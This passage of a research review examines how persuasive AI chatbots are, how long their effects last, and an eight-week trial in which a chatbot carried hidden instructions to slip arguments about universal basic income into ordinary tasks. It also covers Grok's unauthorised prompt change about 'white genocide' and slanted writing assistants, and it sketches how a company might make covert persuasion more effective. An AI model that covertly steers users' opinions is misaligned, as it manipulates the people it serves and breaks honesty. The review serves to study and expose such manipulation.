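The third explanation is that people may not bother to argue back against a chatbot. When people defend an opinion, they have to come up with reasons for it, and these reasons can strengthen the opinion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung on whether people argue less with an AI.

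In one study, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite view. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot changed their minds more. They also disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

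In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Three further tests support this account:

- When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.
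- The same happened when the researchers asked participants to try to persuade their partner.
- When participants received a one-way message that they could not answer, the AI had no advantage over a human.

This is good evidence that arguing less makes people easier to persuade, at least on everyday questions of preference. However, other researchers who varied the label found no benefit from calling the partner an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or an expert. All were talking to GPT-4o, and conspiracy belief fell by about the same amount in both groups. Giving the model a more human conversational style made no difference either. The label may not have been very convincing, since only 45% of those told they were talking to an expert clearly wrote about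 their partner as a human, and 21% suspected an AI. But the result stayed the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite of what Tomaino reports. Their participants discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back, but those who knew they were talking to an AI saw it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If these people were harder to persuade, excluding them would exaggerate the advantage of the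 human label.

According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, found that people were more open to opposing messages if they believed an AI had written them. These people saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a strong warning that the model was politically biased reduced how persuasive people found it by 0.31 standard deviations.

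The topic may explain much of the disagreement. Few people have strong evidence for exercising in the morning, so their opinion may rest mostly on the reasons they think up while arguing. With a conspiracy theory, the chatbot's evidence can persuade people whether or not they argue. With a health question, people may already be wary of an AI. Nobody has compared these topics directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

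The label is also unlikely to explain why chatbots beat expert debaters, because participants in those contests were not told what they were talking to, though many may have guessed when a 300-word answer arrived within a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast answers could also make people argue back less by leaving them little time to think of objections.

### How the mechanisms work together

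An example shows where each mechanism could act. Suppose a town wants to replace the parking spaces on its high street with a bus lane. Ruth opposes the plan and discusses it with a chatbot instructed to support it. She writes that the shops will lose customers who come by car.

The chatbot replies almost at once, in about 250 words. It calls her concern reasonable, then describes how shoppers in a similar town travel, gives sales figures from two streets that lost their parking, and lists the hours when vans could still unload.

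The reply is effective partly because it answers the objection she raised. A council leaflet might have devoted half its text to air quality, which she never mentioned. She had just told the chatbot what worried her, so it did not need a detailed profile of her.

The number of claims in the same reply also helps persuade Ruth. Her brother has a shop on the street, so the unloading hours may be the one detail that matters to her, and a chatbot that makes more claims is more likely to mention such a detail. Each claim may also persuade her a little, or a long list may simply make the case look strong. The experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right. The polite opening probably contributes little, judging by the conspiracy experiments.

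Ruth could now object that the other town has a large car park around the corner. If a neighbour had quoted the same figures, she might have said so and thought of two more objections. But she assumes that the chatbot will not change its position, so she asks whether the buses would run on Sundays. Reduced resistance has its effect here, as she never makes her best objection and gives the chatbot something new to address. If she distrusted AI on this subject, the same assumption might instead make her discount the whole reply.

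### Brief remarks during other tasks

Suppose instead that Ruth asks the chatbot to plan her Saturday errands, and it adds that the high street will be much easier to reach once the bus lane opens. She did not ask about the bus lane and may not notice that the remark favours one side.

A single sentence in a reply about something else lacks most of the advantage of quantity, because it makes one claim, while the unrestricted AI in the contests made about 37 per conversation. A short text may still persuade, because the first claims seem to count for more than later ones. The slowed AI moved opinions by almost 10 points with about a dozen claims. But it made them in a conversation about a single issue, and none of these experiments tested such a remark.

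A chatbot could sometimes still tailor its argument to the reader during an unrelated task. The single message about conspiracy theories worked well without any back-and-forth, but only after the reader had set out their reasons in detail. A chatbot helping with something else would need to have those reasons already, for instance stored from an earlier conversation. Otherwise, its remark would be more generic.

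People who want a shopping route would probably not resist much, since they have little reason to start a debate about buses. This would not give the chatbot a special advantage, because a friend or an advertisement might influence Ruth just as easily. In Tomaino's experiments, the AI's advantage disappeared when people could not argue back, and a passing remark that nobody bothers to answer is a similar situation.

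Hiding a chatbot's aim to persuade doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. In a shopping experiment described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot openly promoted and labelled such products, compared with 40.7% when it was instructed to conceal that it was persuading them. This is likely because a chatbot can't argue fully for a product while hiding that it is promoting it.

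One brief remark should therefore persuade much less than an open conversation. A chatbot that someone uses every day could make hundreds of such remarks, but these experiments were not designed to test whether the effects of repeated messages accumulate.

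## How long do the effects last, and do they build up?

Whether an effect lasts and whether it grows are separate questions. A person may still hold a new view months after a single conversation with a chatbot. With weekly conversations, they may move a little further each time, but they may also slip back in between and never move much beyond the first shift. In several trials, researchers have followed people after a single conversation, and in some the effect lasted at least two months. There is far less evidence on whether the effects of many conversations add up.

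### Two months after one conversation

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided the first strong evidence of a lasting effect, and the later conspiracy experiments built on it. In its first experiment, about 760 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the theory with 60% of them and discussed a neutral topic with the rest. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second.

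The researchers asked the same people again after 10 days and after two months, and belief had not clearly moved back toward its original level. The estimated change over the two months was 0.03 points, with a plausible range of about 2 points in either direction, so close to 100% of the effect lasted.

About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and these may have been the people who had gone back to their old belief. When Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had, the effect was 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the original. That would still be an unusually durable effect for a conversation of about eight minutes.

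A second, larger experiment found an immediate effect of 12.3 points but had no follow-up, so the two-month result comes only from the first experiment.

The study has also needed a correction. In 2026 *Science* published an editorial expression of concern, which warns readers about possible problems while a journal investigates. As Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains, the researchers had not applied their rules for excluding participants consistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190. Belief still falls by about 20%, and the effect still lasts two months. (The figures in points above come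 from the version before the correction.)

Other researchers have found the same immediate effect. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In November 2026, the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, pooled nine trials of conversations about conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that the average fall in belief was 0.45 standard deviations (SD). This figure doesn't measure how long the fall lasted.

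The pooled effect is much smaller than the 1.15 SD in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because everyone in that experiment started above 50 on the scale. Their answers probably varied less than usual, so a change of the same number of points would equal more standard deviations. But the original effect may also have been unusually large, and if so, its persistence may not be typical either.

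### Effects that fade

Effects on political opinions seem to fade faster. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the effect was about 13 percentage points right after the conversation, and their cost estimate assumed an effect of 5 points a month later. If the two figures are comparable, about 38% of the effect remained after a month.

Velez and colleagues measured how much the effect faded in a side test within their longer trial. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, so 60% of the effect remained. Both estimates are fairly imprecise, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

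The longest follow-up after a single conversation comes from a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025). Participants talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about one of two unpopular ideas, legal markets for kidneys and free trade. The chatbot argued from consequences, moral duties or emotion, or told a story. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable effect. When the author combined the approaches, some change remained after eighteen weeks.

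These results are consistent if the other approaches still had effects at seven weeks that were too small to detect separately but could be detected in the larger sample of all the groups combined. The thesis is only weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them could be due to chance.

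The thesis also reports that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to attitude change. This is only a correlation, and a conversation may be more memorable because it changed someone's mind. But the finding suggests that people can keep a new opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. If so, they could also keep an opinion based on a false claim without remembering the claim well enough to check it.

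One possible reason that conspiracy beliefs stay weakened while political opinions drift back is what people hear afterwards. Someone who has stopped believing a theory about the moon landing may not come across it again for months, but someone persuaded by a chatbot to support a higher minimum wage goes back to the same friends, news and party, and many of them will repeat the case against it. The kind of argument may also matter. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific pieces of evidence, and a person who has learned that a photograph was misdated has no obvious reason to trust it again. Researchers have not tested these explanations against each other.

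### A corrected belief is not a skill

A person may keep a corrected belief for months and still be no better at judging the next false claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. Participants first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched the web and tried to persuade people of the right answer. The researchers had already removed the items it got wrong.

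While people were using the chatbot, their accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points on average. When they had started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. The gain was no smaller in the last session than in the first, so people had not become less responsive to the chatbot.

Participants showed no sign of having become better judges either. At the start of the last session, before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, though this difference could be due to chance. On the new items shown after the chatbot conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, a clear fall. Almost all of the fall came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

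Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have weakened people's ability to detect fakes. The trial cannot establish this because it had no group that judged the same kinds of items for four weeks without a chatbot. People who have done a 40-minute task twice before may put less effort into the end of the third session, with or without AI. The researchers acknowledge that the partial recovery between sessions fits tiredness as well as dependence. The trial better supports the conclusion that three sessions with a persuasive and accurate chatbot taught people little they could use without it.

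A person who asks a chatbot about every doubtful headline would be right more often for as long as they kept asking. Someone comparing users with non-users might conclude that the users had learned something, when they were just getting the same help from the chatbot each time.

### What adding up would look like

A simple model shows how persistence limits accumulation. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what chatbots do. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, always in favour of the same position. Each conversation adds an effect *e*, and a share *r* of the total survives until the next one. The shift is *e* after the first conversation, *e* + *er* after the second and *e* + *er* + *er*² after the third. After *n* conversations, it is

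*e*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

This example uses 0.36 SD for *e*, the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. It also uses 0.36 for *r*, which is close to the 38% that the figures from Chen and colleagues suggest. The two values are equal by coincidence. The shift is then 0.36 SD after one conversation, 0.49 after two and 0.54 after three. It levels off near 0.56, where the amount lost each month equals the amount a new conversation adds.

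So a year of monthly conversations would have only about one and a half times the effect of a single one. The effect would also wear off quickly, falling to 0.20 SD a month after the last conversation and 0.07 SD a month later.

The result depends heavily on *r*. The table also shows results for *r* = 0.48, the value from the side test on social media if its effect kept fading at the same rate for a full month, and for *r* = 0.90 as a comparison.

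| Share surviving each month | After 3 conversations (SD) | After 12 conversations (SD) | One month after the 12th (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.58 | 2.32 |

The shift of 2.58 SD in the last row is hard to believe, because it would put the average user above more than 99% of the control group. If the effects didn't fade at all, as in the two-month follow-up on conspiracy theories, the shift predicted by the model would grow without limit. But a person who has stopped believing a theory cannot stop believing it again, so a second conversation could change their belief much less.

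The problem is the untested assumption that effects are additive, so that the twelfth conversation adds as much as the first. There are good reasons to expect later conversations to add less. The chatbot will have used its best arguments early on, the people who were easiest to persuade will already have moved, and others may get bored or notice that the chatbot always takes the same side. The assumption is even less plausible when conversations are more frequent. With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, it implies that the shift would level off at 1.7 SD instead of 0.56.

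Later conversations could have larger effects than the first. A chatbot with memory can return to an objection it failed to answer last time, and by then the user may have come to trust the chatbot. Repetition might also make the effects fade more slowly, much as reviewing vocabulary helps people remember it.

The model also assumes a constant rate of fading, and the Waterloo results suggest this may be wrong. If most of an effect disappears within weeks but a small part is permanent, those parts could add up. Suppose a tenth of each conversation's effect never faded. That would add 0.036 SD a month, too little for most trials to detect, but after a year the total would be 0.43 SD, more than the full effect of one conversation.

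To test whether the effects add up, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one conversation, several or none, and then question them all on the same dates. The existing trials of repeated use were designed for other purposes.

### Four weeks of conversation

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who each talked with a chatbot once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person used the same model and discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Every conversation had ten turns, after which participants rated, among other things, how strongly they still held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their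 views.

People's convictions stayed fairly stable over four weeks, according to *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). Participants reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed thinking hard.

Convictions stayed stable in Talk2AI, but the study cannot establish whether repeated conversations add up, because it had no group without AI. Without one, there is no way to tell how four weeks of news, reflection and answering the same questions would have affected convictions on their own. Random assignment can show differences between the four models, but not the effect of talking to any of them.

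Another difficulty is that participants first rated their conviction only after the first conversation. If that conversation changed their views and the next three added little, the ratings would look flat. The simple model predicts a similar pattern, since two-thirds of the eventual shift comes from the first conversation when *r* is 0.36.

The chatbots were also not told to move everyone in the same direction. Their hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument, keep replies to about 100 words and not let the participant change the subject. They could have criticised the reasoning of both a person worried about climate change and a person who doubted it, and any effects might then have cancelled out in the average. The link with personality relies on participants' own judgements of how much they had changed, and people who trust a chatbot may be more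 willing to credit it with changing their minds. The evidence therefore does not fully support the word "only" in the title.

The trial by Velez and colleagues had a proper control group and a consistent direction. The effect did not clearly grow from week to week, but the chatbot only made brief, covert remarks in conversations about other things, so each exposure was much weaker than a full conversation.

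### Growing closer in five days

Repeated use may also influence people indirectly, by changing how they see the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for advice on their relationships with other people. For one group, the chatbot had no information about the person and no record of earlier conversations. For the second, it had summaries of the person's earlier conversations. For the third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

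In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session. The average rating rose by 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by 0.14 points a day each. Personalisation made no detectable difference to the level of closeness or competence or to how fast they rose, although people in the two personalised groups clearly noticed that the chatbot knew more about them. (Akbulut and colleagues also express the daily rise in closeness as 0.19 SD. They divided by the variation left over after allowing for differences between people, so this figure is not comparable with the effects on opinion above.)

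People also became more willing to follow the advice. Those with a personalised chatbot were less willing than the others after the first session, perhaps because they found its familiarity intrusive, but the group with the questionnaire profile partly caught up over the week. Every group came to share personal information more often, and the increase was fastest when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. By the end, participants found it more acceptable for people in general to share intimate information with a chatbot or seek friendship from one.

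Personalisation therefore mattered less than repeated use for closeness and perceived competence, but it still had some effect. The evidence about personalisation is also stronger than the evidence about repetition, because Akbulut and colleagues assigned the type of personalisation at random, whereas every group used a chatbot every day. No comparison group did something else for the five days, so the daily rise could partly reflect participants' growing comfort with the study itself. The topic also changed each day, and some topics may have led to more intimate conversations than others.

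A closer relationship with a chatbot could make it more persuasive later, though the trial did not measure this. In the conspiracy experiments, each step up in trust was associated with about 2 more points of persuasion. As a rough estimate, if a week of use raised trust by half a step, and if trust caused the extra persuasion, a conversation that would have moved someone by 11 points would move them by about 12. That is a modest gain from a week, but it is unknown whether closeness keeps growing at the same rate for months.

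### What long trials can miss

The longer a trial runs, the more people drop out, and those who stay are rarely a random sample. Dropout varied greatly between these trials.

| Trial | Length | Share who did not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Two months | 14% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | 10% |
| Rani and colleagues | Four weeks | 27% |
| Talk2AI | Four weeks | 69% of those who registered |

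People who find a chatbot irritating or unconvincing have less reason to return to it. A trial that analyses only those who finish may therefore exaggerate the chatbot's influence, especially when most of those who registered are missing from the analysis, as in Talk2AI.

Equal dropout across groups only helps with comparisons between those groups. In the five-day trial, people left the three groups at similar rates, which makes the comparison of personalised and ordinary chatbots more credible but does not show how closeness would have developed among those who left. Costello and colleagues use a more informative check, counting everyone missing as having returned to their old belief. This check requires a starting value for each person and becomes useless when most people are missing.

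Repeated questioning can distort the results of people who stay. A person who has just told a researcher that they are 60% sure of something may give a similar answer later to appear consistent, which could make an effect look more durable than it is. A control group does not fully solve the problem, because its members would also stick to their earlier answers and the gap between the groups would remain. The risk is greater after 10 days than after two months, when few people will remember where they put a slider. Questions can also change people's answers by making them think about a subject they would otherwise have ignored, or by alerting them to what the study is about. Researchers could measure both problems by waiting until the end of the study to ask some participants for their opinion.

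Even the long trials are short compared with ordinary use, since many people have now used the same chatbot for years. The Waterloo thesis followed people for eighteen weeks after only one conversation. Talk2AI lasted four weeks, and the trial by Velez and colleagues had eight weeks of covert persuasion. People also use chatbots more after six months than at the start, so a trial of a month or two ends before their habits have settled.

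Longer trials are expensive because researchers usually have to pay people to keep taking part, and payment makes their chatbot use less natural. It is also hard to keep a control group away from chatbots for a year when search engines and office software include them. Developers replace their models every few months, so a two-year trial of a commercial product would measure the combined influence of several models, and the first might no longer be available when the results came out.

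## Can a chatbot change views unnoticed over weeks of ordinary use?

The most direct evidence comes from an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which tested covert persuasion and an overt conversation in the same pool of people. Covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), and the conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Part of the gap comes from when the researchers measured each effect and how cautious they told the chatbot to be. Other trials have found larger effects when a chatbot's hidden slant relates to the user's task.

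### The eight-week experiment

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, so they could control its instructions. In summer 2026 they emailed about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Those who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. This was meant to make the service familiar. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

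The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- The control group (1,106 people) used the ordinary chatbot.
- The covert group (1,422 people) used the same chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The overt group (632 people) used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position on UBI.

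Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. It is also a cause an AI company might plausibly promote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for such conversations, mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. The chatbot was to "raise it at most once per conversation, briefly", and to leave it out if nothing in the conversation led to the topic. A user who asked how to budget after losing a job might get the usual advice, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would help people in that position. A second model checked these remarks and deleted closing paragraphs in which they seemed forced.

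### How often the argument reached people

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching this share without the new features would have taken another 11 weeks.

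Some of these mentions did little to persuade. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI, it often described the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. People in the covert group had an average of 1.2 conversations in which it argued the intended side. The 44% who had at least one averaged about 2.7. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A person in that 44% therefore probably read around 150 words about UBI in eight weeks, fewer than in a single overt conversation.

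The trial is therefore a good test of how persuasive a discreet chatbot can be, but not of whether repeated persuasion builds up.

Openings were scarce, and the covert chatbot rarely used them. During the treatment period, participants had an average of about 18 conversations in which, according to a classifier, the chatbot could have raised UBI. In the covert group, it did so in 11% of them. A company less concerned with discretion could have argued its position several times as often in the same conversations.

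### A small effect and a large one

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI and guaranteed incomes, once before the embedded chat and once after it. The covert effect comes from the answers before the chat and the overt effect from those after it. (People outside the overt group had a chat about autumn.)

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
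|---|---|---|
| Effect (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Plausible range (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant in a test the researchers had planned, which looked only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. Support for a monthly payment could have changed by anything from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.7. The trial is more informative about large effects, since its results make an effect much above 0.07 SD unlikely for this issue and this instruction.

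The effect did not clearly grow from week to week. Participants answered one of the UBI questions in seven weekly surveys, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None was distinguishable from zero. However, each estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, and much of the exposure came in the last three weeks, so a gradual rise to 0.034 SD would not have shown up.

People who had more exposure did not change their opinions detectably more. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added, to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted opportunities went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on opinions was about the same in both.

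This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1.2 conversations produced an effect of 0.034 SD, one more would add about 0.03 SD, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size between subgroups.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The covert effect is an intention-to-treat effect, so it also counts people who never came across the argument. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, the whole effect must come from these people, and the average effect on them was

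0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

That is still only about a fifth of the overt effect. The estimate may be slightly too high, because the calculation treats people who saw only a hedged mention of UBI as unaffected.

Timing also matters, because Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect straight after the chat, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the time of the survey. They therefore looked separately at people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI shortly before they answered.

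| Most recent opening | People | Effect on the whole group (SD) | Effect on those reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| Everyone | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.07 |

Among the 289 people with an opening on the same day, the effect on the whole group was 0.122 SD. This pattern is consistent with the effect of a remark fading within days. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise. People who had talked about money or work the day before may also differ from the rest, for instance by talking about these subjects more often.

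Taken at face value, the figures put the overt effect at about 10.5 times the covert one. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about 2 and timing for another factor of about 2, which leaves a factor of about 2.6. Most of that could be because the remarks were short, since long conversations full of information persuade more.

The tenfold difference was therefore measured on the day of the overt conversation, and the difference in lasting influence is probably smaller. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the effect in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues seems to have, it would have been about 0.14 SD after a month, four times the covert effect at the end of the trial.

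### Could a more determined company do better?

Velez and colleagues considered whether their models were simply unpersuasive. Before the trial, they had 1,000 people talk to one of the two models on the service about UBI or another topic. An openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven they tested.

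This resolves the doubt about the models, although DeepSeek was the default and only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude. The doubt about the instruction remains, because the models in this test were allowed to argue at length.

Covert persuasion moved opponents of UBI towards it by 0.057 SD, but moved supporters away from it by only 0.022 SD. Overt conversations had the larger effect on supporters, who moved by 0.42 SD, while opponents moved by 0.22 SD. Among opponents, covert persuasion therefore had about a quarter of the effect of overt conversation, compared with a tenth overall. These comparisons are also imprecise and unplanned, but they suggest that the hedged arguments against UBI held the average down and that a better instruction could have had a larger effect.

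A company could also use tools that the researchers did not. It could post-train the model to be more persuasive, which had large effects in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, or direct the model's web searches to favourable sources. It could also tilt answers on dozens of issues at once. A trial with one issue cannot show whether 20 small shifts in the same direction would change how someone votes. Velez and colleagues reply that such a broad tilt would give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

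Other features of the trial probably made persuasion easier. UBI was a favourable issue, and people should be harder to persuade on subjects that already divide the parties. The researchers also paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the new features steered them towards economics. Without payment, many people would have used the service less, leaving fewer chances to persuade them.

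The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and about half of those in the trial were registered Democrats, while 16% were Republicans. All had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them warier than ordinary users. They had also used the chatbot for only a month, while many people have used theirs for years and may trust it more.

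These features have opposing effects, and the trial cannot show which matter most. Among the most important is probably that the chatbot left almost nine in ten openings unused. Using more of them would have increased exposure but also made the aim easier to notice.

### What users noticed

People partly noticed even the restrained version. Compared with the control group, the covert group agreed more strongly that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). The hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than three times as much as it changed their opinion of UBI.

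These shifts are still small, at about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and only just statistically significant. After the overt conversation, people's ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them were 1.55 SD higher than the control group's ratings after its chat about autumn. The averages also don't show whether a few people worked out what was going on or many had a vague sense that something was off.

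Trust in the service did not fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. The message counts are weak evidence of what would happen to a commercial product, because the researchers paid participants to keep talking. Participants' stated plans to use the service in future may be a better guide, although people often change their behaviour less than they intend to.

To estimate whether pushing harder would make users like the chatbot less, Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had opened covert conversations and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the overt reply brought up universal basic income. No user saw the new replies, but the predictions suggest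 that a chatbot that keeps raising politics would be less pleasant to use.

Suspicion can also make a chatbot's arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party clearly weakened its influence on four topics but made almost no difference on two others. A company that tries too hard to sway users could lose some of them and have less influence over those who stay.

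### Grok and "white genocide"

A crude instruction to a chatbot can be easy to notice, as a real case showed in May 2025. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May, it kept bringing up the false claim that a "white genocide" is taking place in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Grok also brought up the claim in a conversation about sinus treatments.

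When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to Space Daily. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are not reliable, but xAI's explanation partly matched Grok's. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

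Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the person responsible had bypassed the company's review process for such changes. xAI promised extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and published Grok's system prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. The new measures did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed another directive from its instructions, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes.

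The May episode is strong evidence that a single change to a prompt can expose a large public to a political message within hours. Whether the message persuaded anyone is unknown, because nobody measured the views of the people who saw it. Grok raised the subject whatever the question was, which created many chances to persuade users but also led them to notice quickly. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

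### A slant in the task itself

Velez and colleagues used a slant of this less obvious kind in a side test about social media during the four weeks of familiarisation. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to stress the benefits for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. The immediate effect was 0.168 SD, about five times that of the remarks about UBI. Social media was already the topic of the conversation, so the chatbot could slant the whole discussion without waiting for a chance to bring it up.

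An earlier experiment with a writing assistant found an effect of similar size. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

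People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in their posts. The assistant also affected the views they reported. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on attitudes was 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one.

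Some of the effect on the posts came from people who accepted suggestions to finish quickly, since those who spent the least time writing were the most affected. But haste does not explain all of it, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the assistant's slant was still clear in the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

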